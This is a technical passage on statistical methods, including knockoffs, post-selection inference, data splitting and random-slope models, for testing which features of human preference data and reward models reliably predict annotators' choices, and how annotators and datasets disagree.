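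In *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, Dai and Barber (2016) build copies for whole groups of features in linear regression and select or reject each group as a unit. Originals and copies need to be interchangeable only when all members of a group are swapped together. If headings and lists are unrelated to the other features, their copies can be independent of the originals while keeping the 0.92 correlation with each other. This makes an effect of visible structure much easier to detect.

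The FDR and the minimum number of selections then apply to groups. If WIMHF's 32 latents form 24 groups, a list at a 10% target must contain at least ten of those groups. Grouping helps with near-duplicates but slightly worsens the problem of small dictionaries.

An auditor may also want to test a combination of coefficients, such as whether those for headings and lists are equal. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (Cao, Sun and Yao, 2021) introduced Split Knockoffs for such hypotheses, using separate random parts of the data to keep the signs of the null scores independent. *Split Group Knockoffs* (ICML 2026) extends the method to groups of these combinations. It compares language models' behaviour by subject and finds that their disagreement is concentrated in subjects that require more complex reasoning, but it doesn't test the features of a reward model.

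### The closest use on human preferences

A search of arXiv found no paper that applies knockoffs to the features of a reward model, but some recent work is related. *Where to Intervene* (2025) uses knockoffs in reinforcement learning to decide which actions a system needs. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) does not use knockoffs, but it limits false findings when one language model searches for unusual behaviour in another.

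The nearest precedent is older. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, used knockoffs on pairwise human comparisons to find annotators who favour the left or the right side of the screen. Their model predicts annotator $a$'s choice between items $i$ and $j$ as

$$y=\theta_i-\theta_j+\gamma_a+\text{noise},$$

where $\theta$ is an item's score and $\gamma_a$ is the annotator's preference for the left. Most annotators should have a $\gamma_a$ of zero. The method builds a copy of each annotator's column and selects the annotators whose columns beat their copies.

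In simulations with 150 annotators, 50 of whom had a position bias, the method found 48 to 50 of the biased annotators on average. The average share of false selections was 9.5% to 12.6%, against a target of 10%. On a real dataset about human ages, the method flagged 17 annotators. One had chosen the left side 63 times and never the right. Another had chosen left 32 times and right 48 times, which is much weaker evidence of a bias.

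An auditor could replace the item scores in this model with weighted feature differences and build copies of the features rather than of the annotators. The remaining steps would be the same, but nobody seems to have tested whether the method finds the right features in this kind of preference data.

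## Testing and estimating effects after selection

Knockoffs limit the share of false selections, but they don't show how strongly annotators prefer a feature. To estimate this, an analyst would usually refit the model on the selected features and report p-values and confidence intervals. If the analyst used the same comparisons to select the features, the p-values are too small and the estimated effects too large. Selective inference methods correct for this.

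### Why ordinary p-values fail

A useless feature has a 5% chance of passing a test at $p<0.05$. With 32 independent useless features, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%. An analyst might keep the ten features with the largest effects and correct for only ten tests by requiring $p<0.005$. At least one useless feature would still pass in 15% of analyses instead of the intended 5%, because the analyst chose those ten from all 32. Correcting for all 32 tests, with a threshold of 0.0016, lowers the rate to 5%.

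Selecting features with an L1 fit can make the test meaningless. In the earlier example with 2,000 irrelevant features, a penalty of two standard errors selected about 90. Each entered the model only because its estimate was more than two standard errors from zero, so all 90 would be significant in a refit on the same data.

Checking whether an effect has the same sign in two halves of the data doesn't help much either. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, has a viewer for preference data that recomputes each effect on two halves and marks whether the signs agree. If a feature has no real effect, the signs agree half the time when it was picked at random, but 95% of the time when it was picked because its overall effect was two standard errors from zero, since two halves that combine to give a large effect rarely have opposite signs.

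### Exaggerated effects

Suppose a feature differs between the answers in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the answer with the feature has a true win rate of 55%. The standard error of the observed win rate is five percentage points, so the observed rate must be at least about 60% to reach $p<0.05$. This happens in about 17% of samples, and the observed win rate in those samples averages 62.5%, which overstates the feature's advantage over even odds as 12.5 points instead of 5.

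With 10,000 pairs, the same feature passes in 89% of samples and its reported advantage averages 5.3 points. The exaggeration is therefore mostly a problem for small datasets and rare features. An L1 fit shrinks its coefficients, which partly offsets the exaggeration, but refitting without the penalty removes that offset.

### What a coefficient means in the refitted model

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, define the target of a refitted linear model as the coefficients that would predict best, on average, using only the selected features. A feature's target therefore depends on which other features are in the model. With 32 features there are about 69 billion targets, one for each feature in each possible model.

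In the earlier example, annotators valued examples and reasons equally and ignored length, which had a correlation of 0.6 with each. With unlimited data, the refitted coefficients would be:

| Features kept | Examples | Reasons | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | – | 1.20 |
| Examples, length | 0.44 | – | 0.94 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. A valid confidence interval for length in the second model should contain 0.94, even though annotators don't care about length. Selective inference corrects for the search through the features but not for leaving one out. Lee and colleagues contrast their methods with others that target the coefficients of the true model. Those methods have to assume that the linear model is correct and that few features matter.

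In logistic regression, leaving out a feature changes the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to them. Suppose two independent features each favour answer A in half the pairs and answer B in the other half, with coefficients of 1 and 2. A model with only the first feature gives it a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1, because the missing feature makes the choices look more random. Two audits that keep different features can therefore report different coefficients for lists even if lists have the same effect on the choices in both.

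### Splitting the comparisons

The simplest remedy is to choose the features on one half of the prompts and test them on the other. Because the second half played no part in the choice, ordinary p-values and confidence intervals are valid there, and the selection doesn't exaggerate the estimates. This works with any selection method, including SAFER's, in which GPT-4o decides which latents to keep.

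Using half the data makes the intervals $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times as wide as they would be with all of it. Weak features also become harder to find. If the two answers differ on a feature in 100 pairs, and the answer with the feature wins 60% of the time, the chance of reaching $p<0.05$ is about 52% with all 100 pairs and 29% with 50. The features chosen depend on the random split, so the auditor should fix the split in advance.

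*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) used this design in HypotheSAEs, a forerunner of WIMHF that works on single texts. HypotheSAEs trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, adjusted an L1 penalty until exactly 20 latents remained, and had a language model describe them. Another language model marked which held-out texts fit each description, and a joint regression tested the 20 descriptions at $p<0.0025$. For a dataset of news headlines, the split was 8,800 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for testing.

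Across three datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. The 15 failures may not be false selections, since a description could have failed because it fits its latent badly or overlaps with another description. But the 45 successes are good evidence, because the tests used new texts and relied only on the descriptions' wording. According to the *HypotheSAEs* documentation, testing 20 descriptions on 2,000 restaurant reviews takes about ten minutes and costs $3.50.

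### Conditioning on what the lasso chose

Lee and colleagues use all the data for both steps and correct the test instead. Their polyhedral method works as follows:

1. Run the L1 fit with a fixed penalty, and note which features it selects and with which signs.
2. Find all the outcomes that would have led to the same features and signs. For a linear model, these form a region with flat sides, a polyhedron.
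3. For one coefficient, hold fixed the part of the data that is independent of its estimate. The estimate can then move only between a lower limit $V^-$ and an upper limit $V^+$ before the selection changes.
4. Treat the estimate as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at those limits.

If the true coefficient is $\mu$ and the standard error is $s$, the chance of an estimate of at most $x$ is

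$$F_\mu(x)=\frac{\Phi\big(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\big)-\Phi\big(\frac{V^--\mu}{s}\big)}{\Phi\big(\frac{V^+-\mu}{s}\big)-\Phi\big(\frac{V^--\mu}{s}\big)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 95% interval contains every $\mu$ for which $F_\mu$ at the observed estimate lies between 0.025 and 0.975.

Take a feature that is uncorrelated with the others and enters with a positive sign when its estimate exceeds two standard errors. In units of the standard error, the intervals are:

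| Estimate | Ordinary interval | Polyhedral interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −34.8 to 3.1 |

Strong effects keep practically the same interval after adjusting for selection. A feature that barely passed the cut-off has an interval too wide to be useful because, given that the estimate passed, many true values, including large negative ones, would put it just above the cut-off. The lower end of the interval falls without limit as the estimate approaches the cut-off.

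Lee and colleagues tried the polyhedral method on data about diabetes patients, where the lasso selected four variables. One of them, S3, was significant according to ordinary intervals, but not according to the polyhedral method, data splitting or a simultaneous method. The polyhedral intervals were the shortest of these three.

In *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014), Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues derived similar tests for methods that add features one at a time, and published them in the R package selectiveInference. The p-values are exact for any sample size if the outcomes are normally distributed. Preference labels aren't normally distributed, because each is a win or a loss. Taylor and Tibshirani extended the approach to L1-penalised logistic regression, where the p-values are approximately correct in large samples.

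The calculation must also account for every step that used the labels, including any cross-validation used to choose the penalty. This requires a mathematical description of the selection, which nobody has for a language model's assessment of a latent.

### Adding noise, or covering every model

The very wide intervals come from the sharp cut-off. Tian and Taylor proposed making the cut-off gradual by adding random noise to the data before selection, then conditioning on the outcome of the selection. Data carving, studied in *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving* (2023), selects features on part of the data but tests them on all of it, after correcting for the information already used in selection. Both methods select somewhat less accurately in exchange for shorter intervals.

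Leiner and colleagues' data fission splits the information in each observation instead of splitting the dataset. It's easy to apply to preference labels:

1. Flip each label with probability $p$, and select features using the flipped labels.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the original labels on the selected features. For each pair, add a known constant to the score gap, $+\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ if the flipped label favours answer A and $-\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ if it favours answer B.

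The constant accounts for what the first step revealed about each label. When the two answers are about equally likely to win, selection uses $(1-2p)^2$ of the information and leaves $4p(1-p)$ for the test. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore splits the information into 36% for selection and 64% for the test, which makes the intervals 1.25 times as wide as ordinary ones. Flipping about 15% splits it equally.

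Data fission uses every pair for both selection and testing, which matters for rare features. If a feature varies in 30 of 1,000 pairs, an unlucky split could leave only ten of those pairs for the test. But data fission assumes that the labels are independent and the logistic model is correct. Splitting the data by prompt can at least keep related pairs on the same side of the split.

Berk and colleagues (2013) construct simultaneous intervals that cover every coefficient in every possible model at once, with 95% probability, so they remain valid however the analyst chose the features, even by eye. This guarantee is stronger than that of the polyhedral method or a split, where each interval has its own 5% chance of missing its target, so on average up to 5% of the selected features have intervals that miss their targets. The simultaneous intervals are also wider than ordinary ones, by a factor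 of 1.36 in the diabetes data. With 32 features, the factor ranges from about 1.6, if the features are uncorrelated, to at most 3.5, whatever their correlations.

### One thousand pairs or fifty thousand

For a feature that varies in a tenth of the pairs and has a win rate near 50%, the margins of error on the win rate would be roughly as follows, in percentage points:

| Method | 1,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs |
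|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, invalid after selection | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Half for selection, half for testing | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| Data fission, 15% of labels flipped | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| Simultaneous, 32 features | 15.8 to 34 | 2.2 to 4.8 |
| Polyhedral | 9.8 or more, without limit | 1.4 or more, without limit |

With tens of thousands of pairs, I would split the data. Splitting reduces precision by about half a point, but the auditor doesn't have to describe the selection mathematically or defend a model of the labels.

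With 1,000 pairs and a small dictionary, testing every feature is better than selecting some first. Testing all 32 features on all the pairs, with a correction for 32 tests, gives a margin of 15.8 points. Selecting ten features on one half of the pairs and testing them on the other, with a correction for ten tests, gives a margin of 19.9 points. Splitting is better only when there are more than about 700 candidate features. If the auditor has to search a large dictionary with 1,000 pairs, data fission or data carving makes better use of them than a split, but any method will detect only large effects.

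An auditor with few pairs may be tempted to collect more until a result becomes significant, which is also a form of selection. Testing a useless feature at $p<0.05$ after each of five equal batches gives it a 14% chance of passing at least once. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* offers tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, and combines them with FDR control across the dictionary. These tests check whether removing a latent changes a model's behaviour, but the same kind of test could handle preference labels that arrive in batches.

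### When learning the dictionary counts as selection

WIMHF's autoencoder learns 32 latents from the same pairs later used to test which latents predict preferences. This doesn't by itself bias the tests, because the autoencoder is trained without the preference labels. If the winner and loser were swapped at random in every pair, the dictionary would stay the same, so a useless latent would still have a 5% chance of reaching $p<0.05$. Movva and colleagues include ties when they train the autoencoder, and they randomise which answer comes first, a precaution that knockoffs also need. Dropping latents with poor descriptions doesn't bias the tests either, because that check doesn't use the labels.

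*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) separates the steps even further. It generates features with autoencoders trained on an outside body of text, then formally tests those features on the data of interest.

When latents are chosen using the labels, ordinary p-values computed from the same texts are invalid. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) looks for latents that separate two classes of text. It keeps the 16 to 256 latents whose average activations differ most between the classes, fits an L1 logistic regression with a cross-validated penalty, and ranks the latents by coefficient. If someone shuffled the labels, this procedure would pick different latents that happened to fit the shuffled labels. The paper appropriately treats its latents as hypotheses. Ordinary p-values would also be invalid for SparseRM's 256 latents, even though its dictionary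 was trained without preference labels.

In SAFER and SARM, the latents depend on the labels because reward training shapes the internal states they are computed from. Testing a latent in either, even one picked at random, therefore requires comparisons that were not used in that training.

### WIMHF's significance counts

Movva and colleagues report two counts of significant features for WIMHF across five datasets (LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Reddit). For the first count, they ranked each dataset's features by the size of their coefficients in separate regressions, then put the top ten into a joint regression. Of the 50 features tested this way, 47 were significant.

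The ranking used the labels, so the joint regression's p-values are valid only if the regression used different pairs. Movva and colleagues don't report doing this. The documentation of their software, *What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF)*, mentions optional training and validation splits but doesn't specify which pairs the regressions use. Unless the ranking and the regression used different pairs, the count of 47 is somewhat too favourable.

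Most of the 47 features probably do predict the labels, though. The five datasets had 118 features with acceptable descriptions. If none were related to preferences, about six would reach $p<0.05$ by chance, and fewer than one would reach $p<0.005$, the threshold after correcting for ten tests. Selection alone can't raise that number to 47. The weakest few are still in doubt, as are the sizes of their effects. The largest effect on LMArena, the 31-point loss for refusals, is well established, since its standard error would be only about one point if 50,000 pairs remained after filtering.

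Movva and colleagues also tested every feature separately, correcting for the number of features in each dataset. These tests avoid the selection problem because no feature was left out on the basis of the labels. Of the 118 features, 70 were significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, only seven of 16 were, yet all of the top ten were significant in the joint regression, so at least three were significant there but not when tested separately. Correcting for ten tests rather than 16 gives a slightly looser threshold, which may explain part of the difference. The joint regression also estimates a different quantity, the effect of each feature given the other nine.

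The second count compares WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a method by Findeis and colleagues in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain them. Movva and colleagues took ten features from each method per dataset and controlled for length. They ran one regression for each method and then one with all 20 features together:

| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, together | ICAI, together |
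|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

In the separate regressions, WIMHF had 15 more significant features than ICAI, which is more than the handful that reusing the pairs could have added. ICAI's count may also be too high, because ICAI chose its principles by looking at labelled pairs too. WIMHF therefore probably finds more distinct predictors on most of these datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF is the exception, because four of WIMHF's eight significant features there lost significance once ICAI's principles were added to the model, while all eight of ICAI's remained significant. Both regressions used the same annotators' choices, but the separate one tested what each feature adds to nine others, and the combined one tested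 what it adds to 19.

Counts like these also grow with the size of the dataset. On Community Alignment, the largest of the seven datasets, 29 of 31 features were significant when tested separately, including at least one that changed the win rate by two points or less. An auditor should therefore report the effects with their intervals as well as the count. Movva and colleagues could remove the doubt about reused pairs by ranking the features on half of the prompts and repeating the joint regressions on the other half.

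## Whether different annotators yield the same features

Splitting the prompts in half leaves the same annotators in both halves. A feature could pass every such check and still fail with other annotators, because people can disagree about whether it makes an answer better or worse.

### How pooling hides disagreement

Suppose a feature differs between the answers in every pair, and its coefficient is +0.5 for half the annotators and −0.5 for the other half. The first group chooses the answer with the feature 62% of the time, and the second group chooses it 38% of the time. If both groups label the same number of pairs, that answer wins 50% of the time overall. The pooled coefficient is then zero, so the L1 fit drops the feature, and someone reading the list of selected features would wrongly conclude that no annotator cares about it.

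If 60% of the annotators like the feature, the answer that has it wins 52.4% of the time. The pooled coefficient is then 0.10, which does not match any individual annotator's coefficient. The L1 fit drops the feature at any penalty above 0.024.

Pooling can also select a feature by chance. Suppose the population is evenly split on a feature and the developer hires 20 annotators. There is a 26% chance that at least 13 of them fall on the same side. With a 13–7 split and 500 labels from each annotator, the win rate is about seven standard errors from 50%. The model would select the feature on nearly every half-sample of prompts, but another panel of 20 would be just as likely to lean the other way.

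### Resampling whole annotators

An auditor can detect this by repeating stability selection on half-samples that each contain half the annotators and all of their labels. In the example with 20 annotators, the feature's selection frequency falls from nearly 100% to roughly 80% at a penalty of two standard errors, so it would miss a threshold of 90%.

Which unit is resampled can matter a lot in real data. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. Three model match-ups and six questions gave 18 results. Ten were significant when resampling the story pairs, and five when resampling the annotators. A statistical model that allowed for both sources of variation also gave five.

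GPT-5's stories beat GPT-4o's on overall preference in at least 99.9% of the resamples of story pairs. But when the analysis allowed for differences between annotators, the 95% interval for GPT-5's win rate in one setting ran from 43% to 78%. The annotators clearly differed, with individuals choosing the reasoning model's story between 37% and 80% of the time, but seven annotators are too few to measure those differences precisely.

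### Measuring the spread between annotators

To estimate how far annotators disagree, the auditor can fit a separate coefficient for each annotator, because selection frequencies don't show this. These estimates are noisy. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the odds are close to even, the standard error is about $2/\sqrt n$ with $n$ labels, or 0.14 with 200. Even if annotators had identical tastes, their fitted coefficients would differ by about that much.

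A random-slopes model separates real differences from this noise. Movva and colleagues used one on Community Alignment, where the data identify the annotators:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_a z+\gamma\ell),\qquad \beta_a\sim N(\beta,\tau^2).$$

This is WIMHF's usual regression on a feature's activation and the difference in length, but each annotator $a$ has their own coefficient $\beta_a$. These coefficients have mean $\beta$ and spread $\tau$. Some studies of annotators use only random intercepts, which give each annotator a different baseline, as *Who and What?* (2026) explains for ratings of hateful and offensive text. With preference pairs, a random intercept would only measure each annotator's tendency to choose answer A, so it can't replace the random slope $\beta_a$.

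Movva and colleagues ran a regression for each annotator, then combined the coefficients, accounting for their standard errors. The table shows their five most divisive features and one of the least divisive. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures using the normal distribution.

| Feature | Mean $\beta$ | Spread $\tau$ | Annotators leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
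| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The calculated share of annotators who prefer paragraphs to lists is $\Phi(-0.37/0.42)=\Phi(-0.88)$, or 19%, and the paper gives 18%. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn that people prefer lists, which would be wrong for nearly one annotator in five. For food, 39% lean against the average preference, but hardly any annotators have a strong preference either way. An auditor should therefore report the spread of preferences along with the share of annotators who lean the other way.

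The 19% is an estimate based on the assumed bell curve rather than a count of annotators. The same mean and spread would result if 10% of annotators had a coefficient of 0.89 and the rest had −0.51, or if half had 0.05 and half had −0.79. A histogram of the individual coefficients, corrected for noise, would help distinguish such cases.

Some of the spread may also reflect how consistently annotators choose, rather than their tastes. An annotator who chooses carefully has larger coefficients on every feature than one who often clicks at random. If the overall size of the coefficients varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 50%, direct suggestions would have a spread of about 0.20 even if everyone had the same tastes, which is close to the observed 0.22. The same variation would give paragraphs a spread of only 0.19, well below the observed 0.42, so the disagreement about paragraphs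 is probably real.

Movva and colleagues checked their estimates by splitting the annotators with at least 200 annotations into two halves and estimating $\tau$ for 31 features in each. The halves largely agreed on which features are divisive, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The check doesn't cover the means, so it doesn't show whether both halves would select the same features with the same signs.

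### More labels or more annotators

Extra labels from the same people can't remove the uncertainty about who those people are. With $m$ annotators and $n$ labels each, the standard error of the mean coefficient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+4/n}{m}} .$$

For paragraphs and 200 annotators, this gives:

| Labels per annotator | Standard error, treating labels as independent | Standard error, allowing for annotators |
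|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.030 |

With 200 annotators, the standard error can't fall below $0.42/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.03, however many labels each person gives. Spreading the first row's 10,000 labels over 2,000 annotators would reduce it from 0.036 to 0.022. Collecting them all from 20 annotators would raise it to 0.096.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result for a reward model's prediction loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the loss on the training labels and the loss in the whole population is at most

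$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gm\left(\frac{V_{\rm within}}{n}+V_{\rm between}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac2\delta .$$

$V_{\rm within}$ is the average variance of the loss within one person's labels, and $V_{\rm between}$ is the variance of the average loss between people. More labels per person reduce only the contribution of $V_{\rm within}$ to the bound. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label from each of as many people as possible. But an auditor couldn't estimate $\tau$ from that design, because one label is not enough to measure an annotator's coefficient. An auditor who wants both a low bound and an estimate of $\tau$ could collect a few labels from many people and a few hundred from some of them.

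### Demographic groups

Movva and colleagues also tested whether coefficients in Community Alignment differ by age, country, education, gender or politics. They compared a model with a common coefficient to one with a separate coefficient for each group. After correcting for the number of features, the second model fitted significantly better for 17 combinations of feature and grouping. The preference for paragraphs or lists varied with age, education and gender. Attitudes to sustainability varied with country and politics.

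The p-values are probably too small, because neither model accounts for differences between annotators within a group. Suppose two groups of equal size differ only by chance and each annotator gives 100 labels. For paragraphs, the true standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 2.3 times the one used in the test, and the test would find a significant difference at the 5% level about 40% of the time. The reported p-value for age is $1.8\times10^{-7}$, but with two groups and this correction it would be about 0.025, which wouldn't be significant after adjusting for 31 features. Features with a small spread are much less affected. The auditor could avoid the problem by shuffling the demographic labels between annotators many times and repeating the test.

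A person's demographic group may reveal little about them as an individual. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender was significantly related to the lines after correction, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in their offsets. These lines describe how people use a rating scale, so the result may not apply to feature coefficients.

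### Whether personal coefficients improve predictions

If annotators differ, a model should predict each person's later choices better when it uses that person's own coefficients. Movva and colleagues fitted a shared model to annotators with few labels. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised the AUC on the person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. Fewer conversations were enough when they chose the ones whose answers differed most in format.

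The gain is small partly because 16 conversations say little about one person. A sensible estimate combines the person's own coefficient with the mean, giving the former a weight of

$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where $V$ is its sampling variance. With 16 labels, $V$ is about $4/16=0.25$ and the weight is 0.41. An annotator whose own labels suggest +0.5 would get a coefficient of about −0.01, so the model still wouldn't predict that this person likes paragraphs. With 200 labels the weight would be 0.90.

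People can use a rating scale very differently and still reward the same features. Raj used the same formula for the rating lines. Separate lines reduced the prediction error by 7.0% compared with a common line, and combining them with the mean raised the reduction to 8.6%. But accuracy in predicting which answer people prefer didn't change, because a rising line keeps the answers in the same order.

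*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against personal coefficients. It represents each user's reward as a shared direction in a reward model's internal state plus a personal deviation. On 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, setting all deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Restricting the test to users with the most data made no difference. For new users, deviations fitted to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

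The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues gave two groups of users in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They point out that the real data could still contain preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

The two findings on Community Alignment are compatible. The answers differ in their use of paragraphs in only 16% of pairs, and about 19% of annotators lean against the majority, so the common model has the wrong sign in about 3% of cases. Even knowing every annotator's exact coefficient for this feature would probably raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, and noise in estimating several weights per user could easily cancel that gain. Movva and colleagues changed a single coefficient that they already knew to be divisive, and they measured AUC, which can improve even if the predicted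 winner stays the same in every pair.

### When datasets disagree

The differences between datasets are larger. To compare them, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini mark which answer had more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Using the same judge for every dataset avoids having to match latents from different dictionaries. Several effects changed sign, usually with Reddit and LMArena on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF, while a critical stance raised it on Reddit and lowered it on Community Alignment. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

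A developer who mixed these datasets could get a coefficient near zero for jokes, as with the two opposed groups of annotators. But as with refusals, the prompts and candidate answers may explain part of the difference.

A joke may suit a casual question on Reddit but offend in a conversation about abortion, a topic PRISM participants were encouraged to raise, so the same person could reward it in one setting and penalize it in the other. The jokes themselves also differ, since people wrote the ones on Reddit and chatbots wrote the ones in HH-RLHF, but under GPT-5-mini's label they count as the same feature.

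The candidate answers also limit which disagreements a dataset can show, so it can make people look more alike than they are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering them answers written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When language models answered the same prompts in the usual way, a set of four answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

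To separate people from pairs, an auditor could have each group of annotators judge the other group's pairs. With invented effects of jokes on the win rate, in percentage points, the result might be:

| | Reddit users judge | PRISM annotators judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit pairs | +6 | +4 |
| PRISM pairs | −5 | −8 |

The original datasets differ by 14 points. Changing only the people accounts for two or three of these, and changing only the pairs accounts for 11 or 12. The auditor could then separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers by having the PRISM chatbots answer the Reddit prompts.

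Differences in prompts could also explain some of the spread within Community Alignment, because annotators start their own conversations. Someone who asks for travel plans may prefer lists while someone who asks for advice about grief prefers paragraphs, even if they would agree on the same pairs. The dataset includes more than 2,582 prompts for which at least ten annotators judged the same fixed set of answers. Estimating $\tau$ on only those prompts would remove this explanation.

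Even then, some disagreement may come from ambiguity or subjective interpretation rather than differing values (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators' responses range from stable preferences to choices with no underlying preference. Showing the same pairs to the same people months later would reveal how often their choices change. Recruiting annotators again is feasible, since *PRISM-X* (2026) did so with PRISM participants for a study of personalised chatbots.

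### One reward model or several

A developer who finds real disagreement can keep a single reward model and report the spread. The feature list would give each feature's mean, its $\tau$ and the share of annotators who lean the other way. It should include features with a mean near zero and a large spread, which an L1 fit would omit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a reward model that predicts both a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The standard deviation can flag a controversial answer but doesn't identify the feature that people disagree about.

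A single model still has to choose. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer leaves 49% of people dissatisfied. Their alternative is to learn a set of shared features from everyone's labels and give each person $h$ a separate vector of weights:

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h .$$

For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, using ordinary logistic regression. In tests with artificial raters who liked or disliked each of 13 text properties, 30 labelled pairs were enough to adapt the model well. With ten pairs, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly.

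For comparison, Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model without telling it who gave which label, then refitted its last layer for each rater. Refitting the layer did no better than leaving it unchanged, apparently because training on pooled labels had not produced features for the properties on which raters disagreed. If the same happens in SARM, whose lower layers also train on pooled labels, an audit that refits its weights for each annotator wouldn't reveal the disagreement. The evidence is limited to artificial raters and reward models standing in for groups of people.

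*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives features without annotator identities. It subtracts the model's internal state for the rejected answer from its state for the chosen one in about 550,000 pairs, computes the principal components of these differences, and treats each component as a separate reward function. A new user's labels then determine how to weight them. With a small Gemma model, one component picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. That component was selected as the best of 100 on the same 80 or so examples used to score it, so the 96% is probably somewhat too high, but chance can't explain most of the gap. The components show how chosen and rejected answers differ, which may not be what annotators disagree about.

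Any such model must allow negative weights to represent people who want opposite things. Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with LoRe, an earlier method that allows only positive weights, on artificial users who often disagreed. With one shared direction, LoRe's accuracy was 51% and theirs was 89%. LoRe needed a second direction, pointing the opposite way, to match that accuracy.

Different sets of learned features can give every person exactly the same rewards, just as two dictionaries can span the same subspace, so an auditor shouldn't read one person's weight on "feature 3" as a value that person holds. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only whole reward directions. Their shared direction had a cosine of 0.9999 across ten seeds, but 0.86 across five different splits of the data. They don't report the cosine between directions fitted to separate groups of annotators,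 which would most directly test whether other people yield the same reward.

Penalties can make the components easier to name. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* trains several reward functions, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. The experts behaved much alike without penalties, but specialised when training penalised using many experts at once and having experts that agree too closely. With 50 examples of a new preference, the specialised model improved by 25.8 points, and the same design without penalties improved by 9.6. On a standard preference dataset, the specialised model was two to three points less accurate. Its experts there specialised in subjects such as cooking and fiction, so differences in their weights could reflect what people ask about as well as what they like.

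## Whether a stable feature explains what people value

Suppose a latent labelled "refuses the user's request" reappears when someone retrains the autoencoder, is still selected in half-samples of prompts and of annotators, and has a clear effect on held-out pairs. An auditor can then say that some property of the answers reliably predicts which one people choose. To conclude that people dislike refusals, the auditor also has to show that the label correctly describes that property and that the annotators chose because of it. To conclude that the reward model penalises refusals, the auditor has to show that the model's score depends on the latent.

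### How well a label fits its latent

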